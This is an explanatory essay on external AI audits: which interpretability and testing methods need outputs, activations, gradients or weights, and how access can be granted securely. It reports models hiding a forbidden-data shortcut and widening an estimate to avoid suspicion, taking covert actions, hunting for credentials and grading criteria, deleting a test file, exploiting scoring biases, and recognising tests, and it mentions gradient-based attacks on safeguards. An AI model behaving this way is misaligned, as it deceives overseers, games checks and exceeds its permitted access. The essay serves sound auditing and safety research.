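# Gradient access in external audits of AI models: which methods need it and how it can be given securely

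## Outputs, activations, gradients and weights: what an auditor can be given

In an external audit, a person or organisation independent of the developer tests an AI model or checks claims about it. The developer is the company that trained the model and holds it on its own servers. Auditors look for dangerous abilities, hidden flaws and ways around the model's safeguards, and what they find depends on how much of the model the developer lets them access.

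Auditors can usually only send text to a model and study the text it returns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors rarely if ever receive access to the inner workings of the models they assess. Yet many testing methods require this access, and some need gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. Gradients are difficult to share because they carry information about the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that internal data of this kind makes a model easier to reverse-engineer.

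### A network with six weights

A neural network is a long series of simple sums with adjustable numbers in them. Those numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and anyone who copies them has the model. Large language models have billions of weights, but a network with six is enough to show what an auditor might ask for:

f(x) = 3·relu(2x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network feeds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two hidden units, each of which applies relu. The weights on x₁ and x₂ are 2 and −1 in the first unit and 1 and 1 in the second. The weights from the two units to the output are 3 and 1.

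For the input x = (2, 1), the first unit receives 2·2 − 1 = 3 and the second receives 2 + 1 = 3. Both are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. These intermediate values are the activations. The output is 3·3 + 1·3 = 12. This computation from input to output is the forward pass, and a language model runs one for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from the output and works out how much it would change for a tiny change in each earlier number. These rates of change are the gradients. The chain rule of calculus supplies the method: multiply the rates along each path from a number to the output, then add up the paths. From the activations the path is a single step. The output rises three times as fast as the first activation and exactly as fast as the second, so the gradient for the activations is (3, 1). Each input reaches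 the output along two paths, one through each unit, and a relu with a positive input has slope 1 and so drops out of the product:

- for x₁: 3·2 + 1·1 = 7
- for x₂: 3·(−1) + 1·1 = −2

The gradient for the input is therefore (7, −2). Direct calculation confirms the first component, since raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 increases the output from 12 to 12.07.

Weights have gradients too. The weight of 2 that links x₁ to the first unit is multiplied by x₁, which is 2, and then by the outgoing weight of 3, so its gradient is 2·3 = 6. Raising that weight to 2.01 raises the output to 12.06.

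The backward pass uses numbers computed in the forward pass. At x = (0, 1) the first unit receives −1, relu turns it into zero, and a small change in either input no longer affects that unit's output. The gradient for the input is then (1, 1). The machine therefore has to store what each step produced, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, and for a large model this takes a great deal of memory. The increase in time is more modest. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, reports that computing a full gradient takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as long. A recent textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), gives four to five. One backward pass yields the gradient for every weight in the model, and on either figure the multiple does not grow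 with the number of weights.

Language models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers to produce logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities. A backward pass has to start from a single number, so someone must choose which one to use. It could be the logit of a particular word, or the loss, which measures how far the model is from producing a given text. The gradients depend on this choice. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs researchers' code on large models that it hosts. Its guide, *NNsight Best Practices*, includes an example with two backward passes on the same prompt, one starting from the sum of the logits and the other from the square of that sum. The two passes give different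 gradients. In the small network, starting from the square of the output would multiply every gradient by 24.

Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this makes gradient-based attacks harder on language models than on vision models. In practice, an input gradient for a language model is a gradient with respect to the embeddings, and a method that uses it has to convert the result back into real tokens.

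### Reading, changing and differentiating

Which gradient an auditor needs depends on the task. The input gradient (7, −2) shows how to change an input to increase the output, and attacks on a model's safeguards can use this information. The activation gradient (3, 1) shows which internal parts the output is most sensitive to, here the first unit. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, uses weight gradients to repeatedly shift each weight a little in the direction its gradient indicates.

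Some work on a model's internals needs no gradients. An auditor who can read activations can record the two here, both 3, during a forward pass, and one who can change them can overwrite either before the computation continues. Setting the first activation to 0 lowers the output from 12 to 3, so the first unit accounted for 9 of the 12. Activation patching is the same experiment with a replacement value taken from another input, such as (0, 1), which would supply the 0 used here. It needs only forward passes, but the interface must accept altered activations as well as show the original ones, and a developer can easily allow auditors to read activations without letting them make changes.

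### Three ways gradients can enter an audit

Even when a method needs gradients, the auditor may not need to see them. The possible arrangements differ considerably in what the developer gives up.

In the most direct arrangement, the developer returns the gradients. The auditor sends an input and names a quantity, and the developer's machines run the forward and backward passes and return the numbers 7 and −2. The NDIF example works this way, with the user's code saving and keeping the gradient at a layer's output. An auditor with this access can build new methods freely, but also holds numbers computed from the weights, since 7 is 3·2 + 1·1.

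The developer can instead compute the gradients and return only a result that depends on them, as fine-tuning services do. The customer sends training examples, and the provider runs the backward passes, updates the weights and lets the customer use the altered model. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial training service, splits this process into separate calls. One call takes the user's data and loss function and computes gradients, a second uses them to update the model, and a third generates text from the result. Thinking Machines' reference page for the first call's output, *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput*, lists loss outputs and some metrics, but no field for gradients. Tinker serves models whose weights are already public and lets customers download the weights they have trained, but the developer of a closed model could divide the work in the same way.

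A table of attribution scores is another result of this kind. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the outcome of many activation patches at once. It could run entirely on the developer's machines and return one score for each component of the model. But these scores can still reveal the gradient. Suppose the developer multiplies each activation in the small network by its gradient and returns the scores 9 and 3. An auditor who can also read the activations, 3 and 3, can divide each score by its activation to get the gradient, (3, 1).

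Finally, the auditor can be given the weights. They can then compute any gradient without having to tell the developer which. They can also copy the model, unless they work on a machine the developer controls.

### The scale of 2024

The usual terms for access come from software testing, and most later writers on AI audits start from the definitions by Casper and colleagues. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues also added two categories. With de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as source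 code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They then sorted audit techniques by the access each requires. The table below gives the lowest level of access at which they consider each technique possible, and omits techniques that rely on outside-the-box material.

| Technique | What it draws on | Lowest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks developed on another model, automated search without gradients | Queries | Black-box |
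| Attacks guided by sampling probabilities | Probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient-based attacks, and hybrids that include them | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Latent space attacks, which alter activations instead of the input | Weights or activations | De facto white-box |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations | Weights or activations | De facto white-box |
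| Fine-tuning | Permission to fine-tune | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | Unrestricted access | White-box |

On this account, full white-box access adds only the ability to take a copy of the model. If that is right, a developer could permit every technique in the table without handing over the weights. There was little evidence for this in 2024. Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of an algorithm running on weights the user cannot see, but the service offered only a single operation. They said that more flexible interfaces would be needed, and that designing one that was comprehensive, flexible and secure was an open research problem. OpenAI is now phasing out fine-tuning, and an auditor who relies on a commercial product can lose access when the developer withdraws it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had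 never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027.

The table's grey-box column covers only one common form of grey-box access, in which the auditor can see sampling probabilities. It therefore rules out every technique that uses activations, even though the definition of grey-box access includes them. An auditor who can read activations has more options than the table suggests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question which audit methods are possible at the various levels of access between black-box and white-box.

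For anyone negotiating over gradients, the more serious gap is that de facto white-box access covers both an interface that returns gradients and one that computes them without returning them. Casper and colleagues recognized that what the auditor receives matters, noting that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a model secret, since the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct it. However, they defined their categories by what the auditor can run and whether the auditor can take the weights away.

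### The same colours for different things

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the same four levels, from black-box to white-box, and places each technique on that scale. It puts gradient analysis, meaning searching gradient patterns for backdoors and attributing decisions to input features, at "grey to light-grey-box". Under the 2024 table, however, any technique that uses gradients needs at least de facto white-box access.

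Part of this disagreement is about wording. Casper and his co-authors call de facto white-box access "a very light grey", so it may well be the same as the upper end of Tlaie and Farrell's range. The lower end is harder to reconcile. Tlaie and Farrell define grey-box access by embeddings, activations and sampling probabilities, none of which is a gradient. They also classify circuit-level interpretability, which traces how particular components combine to produce a behaviour, as dark-to-light grey in the text but as white-box in the caption of their diagram. An auditor who agrees to "grey-box access" with their paper in mind may expect gradients, while a developer who has read the 2024 paper by Casper and his co-authors will not expect to supply them.

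Later papers still classify access differently. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the access levels AL1 to AL3, count observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box. Brundage and colleagues move fine-tuning out of the sequence.

| | Casper and colleagues | Tlaie and Farrell | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) | Not placed | Dark grey | Black-box | Grey-box |
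| Activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box to observe, white-box to change | Grey-box for some, white-box for all |
| Gradients | De facto white-box | Grey to light grey | White-box | Not named in the scale |
| Fine-tuning | De facto white-box | Light grey | Grey-box; white-box with a custom loss function | Outside-the-box |

Stephen Casper is an author of three of these four papers, and each of the three classifies fine-tuning differently. The classifications serve different purposes, and a single term can cover several permissions that a developer can grant separately. The terms have different meanings again in incident investigation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a grey-box investigator the logs and prompts of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model, while white-box access extends to the training data.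 The paper calls the colours "a coarse procedural shorthand".

An audit agreement should name the operations it permits rather than rely on shorthand. Brundage and colleagues partly do this in an appendix that lists fine-tuning, model internals and weights separately, but their entry for internals ranges from gradients to chain of thought, and a developer might grant one and refuse the other. For gradients, an agreement has to state which quantity the backward pass may start from, whether the gradient is for inputs, activations or weights, and what the auditor receives. The last point is easy to leave vague. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, an older reference page for the training service described above, describes the result of the backward pass as containing gradients, although the page for the returned object has no field for them. An auditor who may start from any logit and receive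 the gradient for the embeddings could use it to guide an attack step by step. One attribution score per layer would not be enough to guide that attack, even though the developer would still run the backward pass to produce it.

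## Methods that work from outputs or activations alone

### Testing behaviour

The simplest audit is a behavioural test. The auditor writes scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, runs each one many times because replies vary, and scores the replies against a rubric. If the model acts through software tools, the auditor also needs the record of its actions. One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but even many tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves at random in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n tests all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will find nothing, yet the model would misbehave around 100 times in a million uses.

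A model that could deliberately misbehave this rarely would be very hard to catch. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for this ability and reported the results in the model's system card (2026). Researchers told the model to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time, and sampled 4,000 replies. Perfect compliance would have meant about 40 occurrences. The model took the action 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, twice when the prompt only contained a random identifier, and never when it had to find its own source of randomness. Newer models may be better at this.

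Token probabilities let an auditor find some rare replies without waiting for them to appear. The model converts its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If only two tokens were possible and their logits were 5 and 0, the second would have a probability of 0.7%. It would appear about once in 150 samples, but an auditor with access to the probabilities can spot it without sampling. To get the probability of a longer reply, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. However, the auditor has to specify the reply in advance, and harmful behaviour can be worded in countless ways. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer also depends on the reasoning that precedes it.

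The model's chain of thought is also evidence, provided the developer supplies the raw text and not a summary. In one episode in the Mythos Preview card, an early version of the model was told not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. It ran too broad a search, saw the answer by accident and submitted it without saying so. It also widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, and wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". An auditor who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

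Some experiments require permission to edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes one in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Working with OpenAI, it measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The experiment used only text, but an ordinary chat interface does not let users rewrite a model's reasoning halfway through.

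A chain of thought can also leave out important information, and it may be getting less useful. Anthropic reports in its card for the later Mythos 5 that the model's reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

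### The argument for output-only audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that access to the entire learning pipeline is often unnecessary. Their main reason is that an output definitely came from the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. If a hiring tool scores two otherwise identical applicants differently, the auditor can show this without a theory of how the tool works, but would still have to interpret a suspicious pattern of activations.

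Black-box tests also don't depend on the system's internal design, so the auditor can run the same test again after the developer retrains the model or replaces its architecture. Cen and Alur add that such tests protect trade secrets, cost less than the alternatives and let auditors examine a system before deployment, including in situations that have not yet arisen.

They acknowledge that black-box audits cannot establish a developer's intentions or whether it follows best practice, and may not provide what a legal claim requires. To decide when more access is necessary, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption, for instance that the system complies with a rule, and whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold sets the rate of false alarms. Once the parties have agreed on these terms, they can use statistics to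 determine what evidence the auditor needs.

The main difficulty for output-only audits is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, both Anthropic models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they were aware of the evaluation. Cen and Alur's framework shows why more queries would not settle this. If a model that is safe only under test gives the same replies as a safe model, no number of queries will tell them apart, and the auditor needs another kind of evidence.

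Apollo Research concludes that auditors must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. The o3 experiment supports this for one model, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule, because the size of the effect varies with the model and the behaviour. Test awareness also doesn't undermine Cen and Alur's point that black-box methods are independent of architecture. An auditor can reuse a behavioural test on the next model, but tools that read activations usually have to be rebuilt.

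### Reading activations

A large language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token at every layer. A linear probe turns one such list, h, into a single score:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one adjustable number for each number in h, b is one more adjustable number, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The auditor collects activations for labelled examples, such as lies (y = 1) and honest statements (y = 0), and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. This training uses gradients of the probe's loss with respect to w and b, but no gradients of the audited model. With the standard loss, the gradient for w on one example is (p − y)h, which anyone with the activations and labels can calculate. The developer can therefore export the activations once, and the auditor can train as many probes as they like on their own computer.

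An even simpler probe subtracts the average activations of one group of examples from those of the other. In the small network from the previous section, the input x = (2, 1) gives activations (3, 3) and x′ = (0, 1) gives (0, 1), so the difference is w = (3, 2). The dot product of w with each set of activations gives a score of 15 for x and 2 for x′. A new input, (1, 1), has activations (1, 2) and a score of 7, which is below the midpoint of 8.5, so the probe groups it with x′.

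A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also have picked up an irrelevant difference between the groups, such as their wording. A failed probe is inconclusive as well. Linear methods may miss information that a model stores nonlinearly, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

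Probes also find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of fixed directions, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every activation, but the strengths f₁, f₂, … vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any given activation. The auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Training an SAE requires activations from a large body of text but no backward pass through the audited model.

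Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and used it to monitor transcripts from the model's training. The researchers chose features linked to concepts such as deception, then flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation fell in the top 1% of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. SAEs can miss concepts. When the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify, another tool showed repeated references to grading in the model's activations, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They suspected their SAE was too small to have learned one.

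The logit lens translates an intermediate activation into words. A language model normally uses its output matrix only after the last layer, to turn the final activation into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation, which gives a rough indication of the tokens that rank highest at that point. The auditor therefore needs the output matrix, which is part of the weights, as well as the activations, unless the developer does the multiplication and returns the top few tokens. An auditor who is allowed to overwrite activations could also do without the matrix by copying the earlier activation over the final one and reading the resulting logits.

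### Changing activations

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, the auditor needs permission to change them and observe the effect.

Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from an SAE feature or from the difference between two groups of examples. In the small network, adding −0.5 times the direction (3, 2) to the activations (3, 3) gives (1.5, 2), and the output falls from 12 to 6.5, exactly halfway to the output of 1 for x′. Large models are less predictable, and strong steering can make their text incoherent, so researchers compare the results with those of steering in random directions.

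A feature's label is also a poor guide to what steering with it will do. In one test on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a transcript in which the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched the computer's memory for them. Weakening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused to continue. An auditor who had tested only one direction could have misjudged what the feature does.

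Activation patching makes a more specific change. In the example from the previous section, replacing the first activation with its value at x′, which is 0, lowers the output by 9, from 12 to 3. Patching the second activation instead gives 3·3 + 1·1 = 10, a fall of 2. The two effects add up to 11, the whole difference between the original outputs, and most of it runs through the first unit. They add up because the output is a weighted sum of the two activations, but they generally do not in a deep network, where later layers recombine the results of earlier ones.

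Each component requires its own forward pass, so testing 10,000 components takes 10,000 patched runs plus the two original runs. Attribution patching reduces this number. The auditor also has to choose a second input that differs from the first in the relevant respect, because the result measures only the difference between the two.

A patch, which replaces one activation with another, may have no effect because it is in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet and found signs in its activations that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". At the end of that line, they steered the model along a direction from "rabbit" towards "mouse". Strong enough steering eliminated the "rabbit" endings, though it succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright did not change the ending. The same replacement worked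 on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for which earlier research had located the layer where the planning happens.

### Tools that need more access to build than to run

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

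A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a particular question. It consists of two language models. The first, the activation verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

‖h − R(z)‖²

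where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. If the description omits something important, the reconstruction suffers. Nothing in the formula requires the description to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both models on written summaries of text.

The audited model stays frozen and supplies only activations, but the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of it, and training runs backward passes through those copies. An auditor who builds an NLA this way therefore needs the weights or a service that trains copies on the developer's machines. The same is true of activation oracles that start from a copy. An auditor who has only exported activations could start from a public model instead, but that model would first have to learn how the audited model encodes information. Even an exact copy produces nonsense at first, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, because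 it has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input.

Running a finished NLA takes much less access. The developer can keep both models and the activations on its own machines, let the auditor choose a token, and return only the description. The developer may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions, though they did not study this carefully. However, the auditor then depends on a tool that the developer built and controls.

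| Method | Access needed to build it | Access needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | None | Queries |
| Reading the reasoning | None | Raw chain of thought |
| Token probabilities | None | Probabilities or logits |
| Linear probe | Activations for labelled examples | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | Activations |
| Logit lens | None | Activations and the output matrix |
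| Steering | Activations for contrasting prompts, or an SAE | Permission to add to activations |
| Activation patching | None | Permission to read and replace activations |
| Activation oracle or NLA, as usually built | A copy of the model that can be trained | Activations, or the tool's answers |

NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a public model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after the initial training on summaries. Describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. The descriptions also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

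Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test of whether NLAs help with auditing. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. AI agents then had to find the common cause of dozens of such odd behaviours. In this test, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those had other interpretability tools. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the common cause.

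### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used several of these tools to investigate whether Mythos Preview recognised its safety tests. The tests were automated conversations in which another AI system put the model in difficult situations. The researchers first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then searched the model's text for statements that it was being tested. This search requires only outputs and the raw chain of thought.

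To find unexpressed test awareness, they applied an activation verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant", the marker that opens each of the model's turns. A grader then checked the verbalizer's descriptions for signs of it. This step used activations at one position per turn and a verbalizer that Anthropic had trained from an earlier version of the model.

They found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the remaining 7.6%. Apollo Research notes that awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns and only in the text in 0.8%. It appeared in both in the other 0.3%. An auditor who could read only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed about six in seven cases. These figures depend on the verbalizer, which can be wrong, and more turns were ambiguous than clearly showed awareness.

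The rate also depends heavily on whether the researchers counted turns or whole conversations. When they counted conversations, 28.7% showed unspoken awareness. For comparison, they examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Seven of those turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. This low rate suggests that the verbalizer does not report test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes conversations.

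The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test. The probe needed only activations and some arithmetic, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 6.5% figure comes from the verbalizer alone. Both methods flagged some of the same transcripts. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. Its text discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". The model might well have refused whether or not it recognized a test.

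Anthropic used steering to test whether awareness changed the model's behaviour. The researchers used contrasting prompts to derive three directions, which represented awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They suppressed each direction at every layer during the tests. The steering strength was 0.1 times the average size of an activation in the middle layer, about the most they could apply without making the model produce odd text. They used random directions as a control. The researchers needed to read activations to build the directions and alter activations to run the tests, but they did not need a backward pass.

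The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it increased the most, followed by smaller increases in deception and in following harmful instructions from the company deploying it. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview with slightly different scenarios, so the results do not measure how much the 6.5% affected the final model's results.

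Gradients played only a small part in Anthropic's wider study of the model's internals. In some cases the researchers used them to identify which SAE features influenced an output. An outside auditor could repeat the measurements of test awareness without gradients if Anthropic ran the verbalizer and let the auditor change activations.

Apollo Research also cites a figure of 16% for unspoken test awareness, which comes from a test of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. The model never said that it suspected a test. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The 16% can't be compared with the 6.5% of turns in Mythos Preview, because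 one token out of 50 was enough to count a whole transcript.

Other checks support the method as a relative measure. Steering Opus 4.6 towards test awareness raised the NLA's figure on all six evaluations tried, and steering away from it lowered the figure. Making test prompts more realistic never raised the figure, though several of the changes in it could be due to chance. However, in a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model's own text showed, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens seldom came from the relevant passage.

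Later models appear to show more evaluation awareness, but Anthropic has changed how it measures this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the company's threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each transcript, and a transcript counts only if awareness appears to have shaped one of the model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outside auditors could investigate this if developers let them steer the model, one of the forms of access that Apollo Research requests.

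## Methods that need a backward pass or the weights

Steering and patching test one change to a model at a time. A single backward pass estimates the effect of changing each input, activation and weight, so an auditor can search millions of candidates for the few worth testing. The estimates are exact only for tiny changes, and many of the errors in gradient methods come from using them for larger changes.

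### Saliency and integrated gradients

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how sensitive the output is to it. The simplest kind is the input gradient itself:

sᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here F is the output the auditor has chosen, such as a logit. In the small network, the map for x = (2, 1) is (7, −2). A language model's input gradient has one number for every entry of every token's embedding, often thousands per token, so researchers usually condense it to one score per token. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using such attributions to check whether sensitive attributes rank high in a model's decisions. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model relies on applicants' names needs only the scores for the names, so the developer doesn't have to share the gradient.

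A low score does not prove that the model ignored something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line counterexample:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

If a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this flattening saturation. An auditor can detect it by removing the part of the input with low gradient scores and running the model again. If the output changes a lot, the gradient was misleading.

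Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The auditor picks a neutral baseline input x′, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the counterexample, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. In the small network, the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 1). The gradient for x₁ is 1 until x₁ reaches 0.5, where the first relu switches on, and 7 after that. Its average is 5.5, so the attribution is 2 · 5.5 = 11. The second input has an attribution of 0 because it equals its baseline value.

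The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), here 12 − 1 = 11. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. An auditor can use it to check the total with two forward passes, even if the developer computed the attributions and disclosed no gradients. The check would not catch a mistake in how the total is divided among the inputs.

The method takes more computation than a plain saliency map, because it approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, both units are on along the whole line, and the attributions become 14 and −2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. Averaging may not remove saturation entirely, because much of the line can lie in a nearly flat region. *Investigating Saturation Effects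 in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how the gradients in that region affect the result.

A saliency map can also look convincing while reflecting little of what the model has learned. A randomisation test checks for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and recomputing the map. If the map barely changes, it mostly reflects the input or the network's architecture. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input are especially prone to this, because the outline of an image can show through whatever the weights are. Auditors can discard map types that fail the test and confirm the rest by changing the highlighted parts of the input. An auditor who works through an interface has to request the randomisation test specifically, because it requires running the model with altered weights.

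### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a forward pass for every activation it replaces. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects of all these replacements from one gradient:

Δ̂ = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂F/∂a

The term in brackets is the change in the activation a between the two inputs, and the gradient comes from the run on x. In the small network, with x = (2, 1) and x′ = (0, 1), the first activation goes from 3 to 0 and its gradient is 3, so the estimate is (0 − 3)·3 = −9. The estimate for the second activation is (1 − 3)·1 = −2. Both estimates are exact because the output is a weighted sum of the two activations.

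The same formula gives (0 − 2)·7 = −14 for the first input, but the true change is −11. As x₁ falls from 2, the output drops at a rate of 7 until x₁ reaches 0.5, where the first relu switches off and the rate falls to 1. The estimate is worse in the opposite direction. The gradient for x₁ at x′ is only 1, so the estimated effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 2 is an increase of 2, when the true increase is 11. An audit report should therefore state which of the two runs supplied the gradient.

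Attribution patching is appealing because it takes far less compute than patching each component separately. In a model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer (the components that move information between tokens), patching every head at every position of a 1,000-token prompt takes 80 × 64 × 1,000 = 5.12 million forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching needs less than a millionth of the compute in this example. The gap is wider for individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

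Tlaie and Farrell list attribution patching among the techniques possible "without needing full model access", although it needs gradients. Their claim holds if the developer runs the backward pass and returns only the scores. An auditor who can only read and replace activations cannot use the method.

Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the formula combines the change in u's output with the gradient at v's input:

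Δ̂(u→v) = (aᵤ(x′) − aᵤ(x)) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

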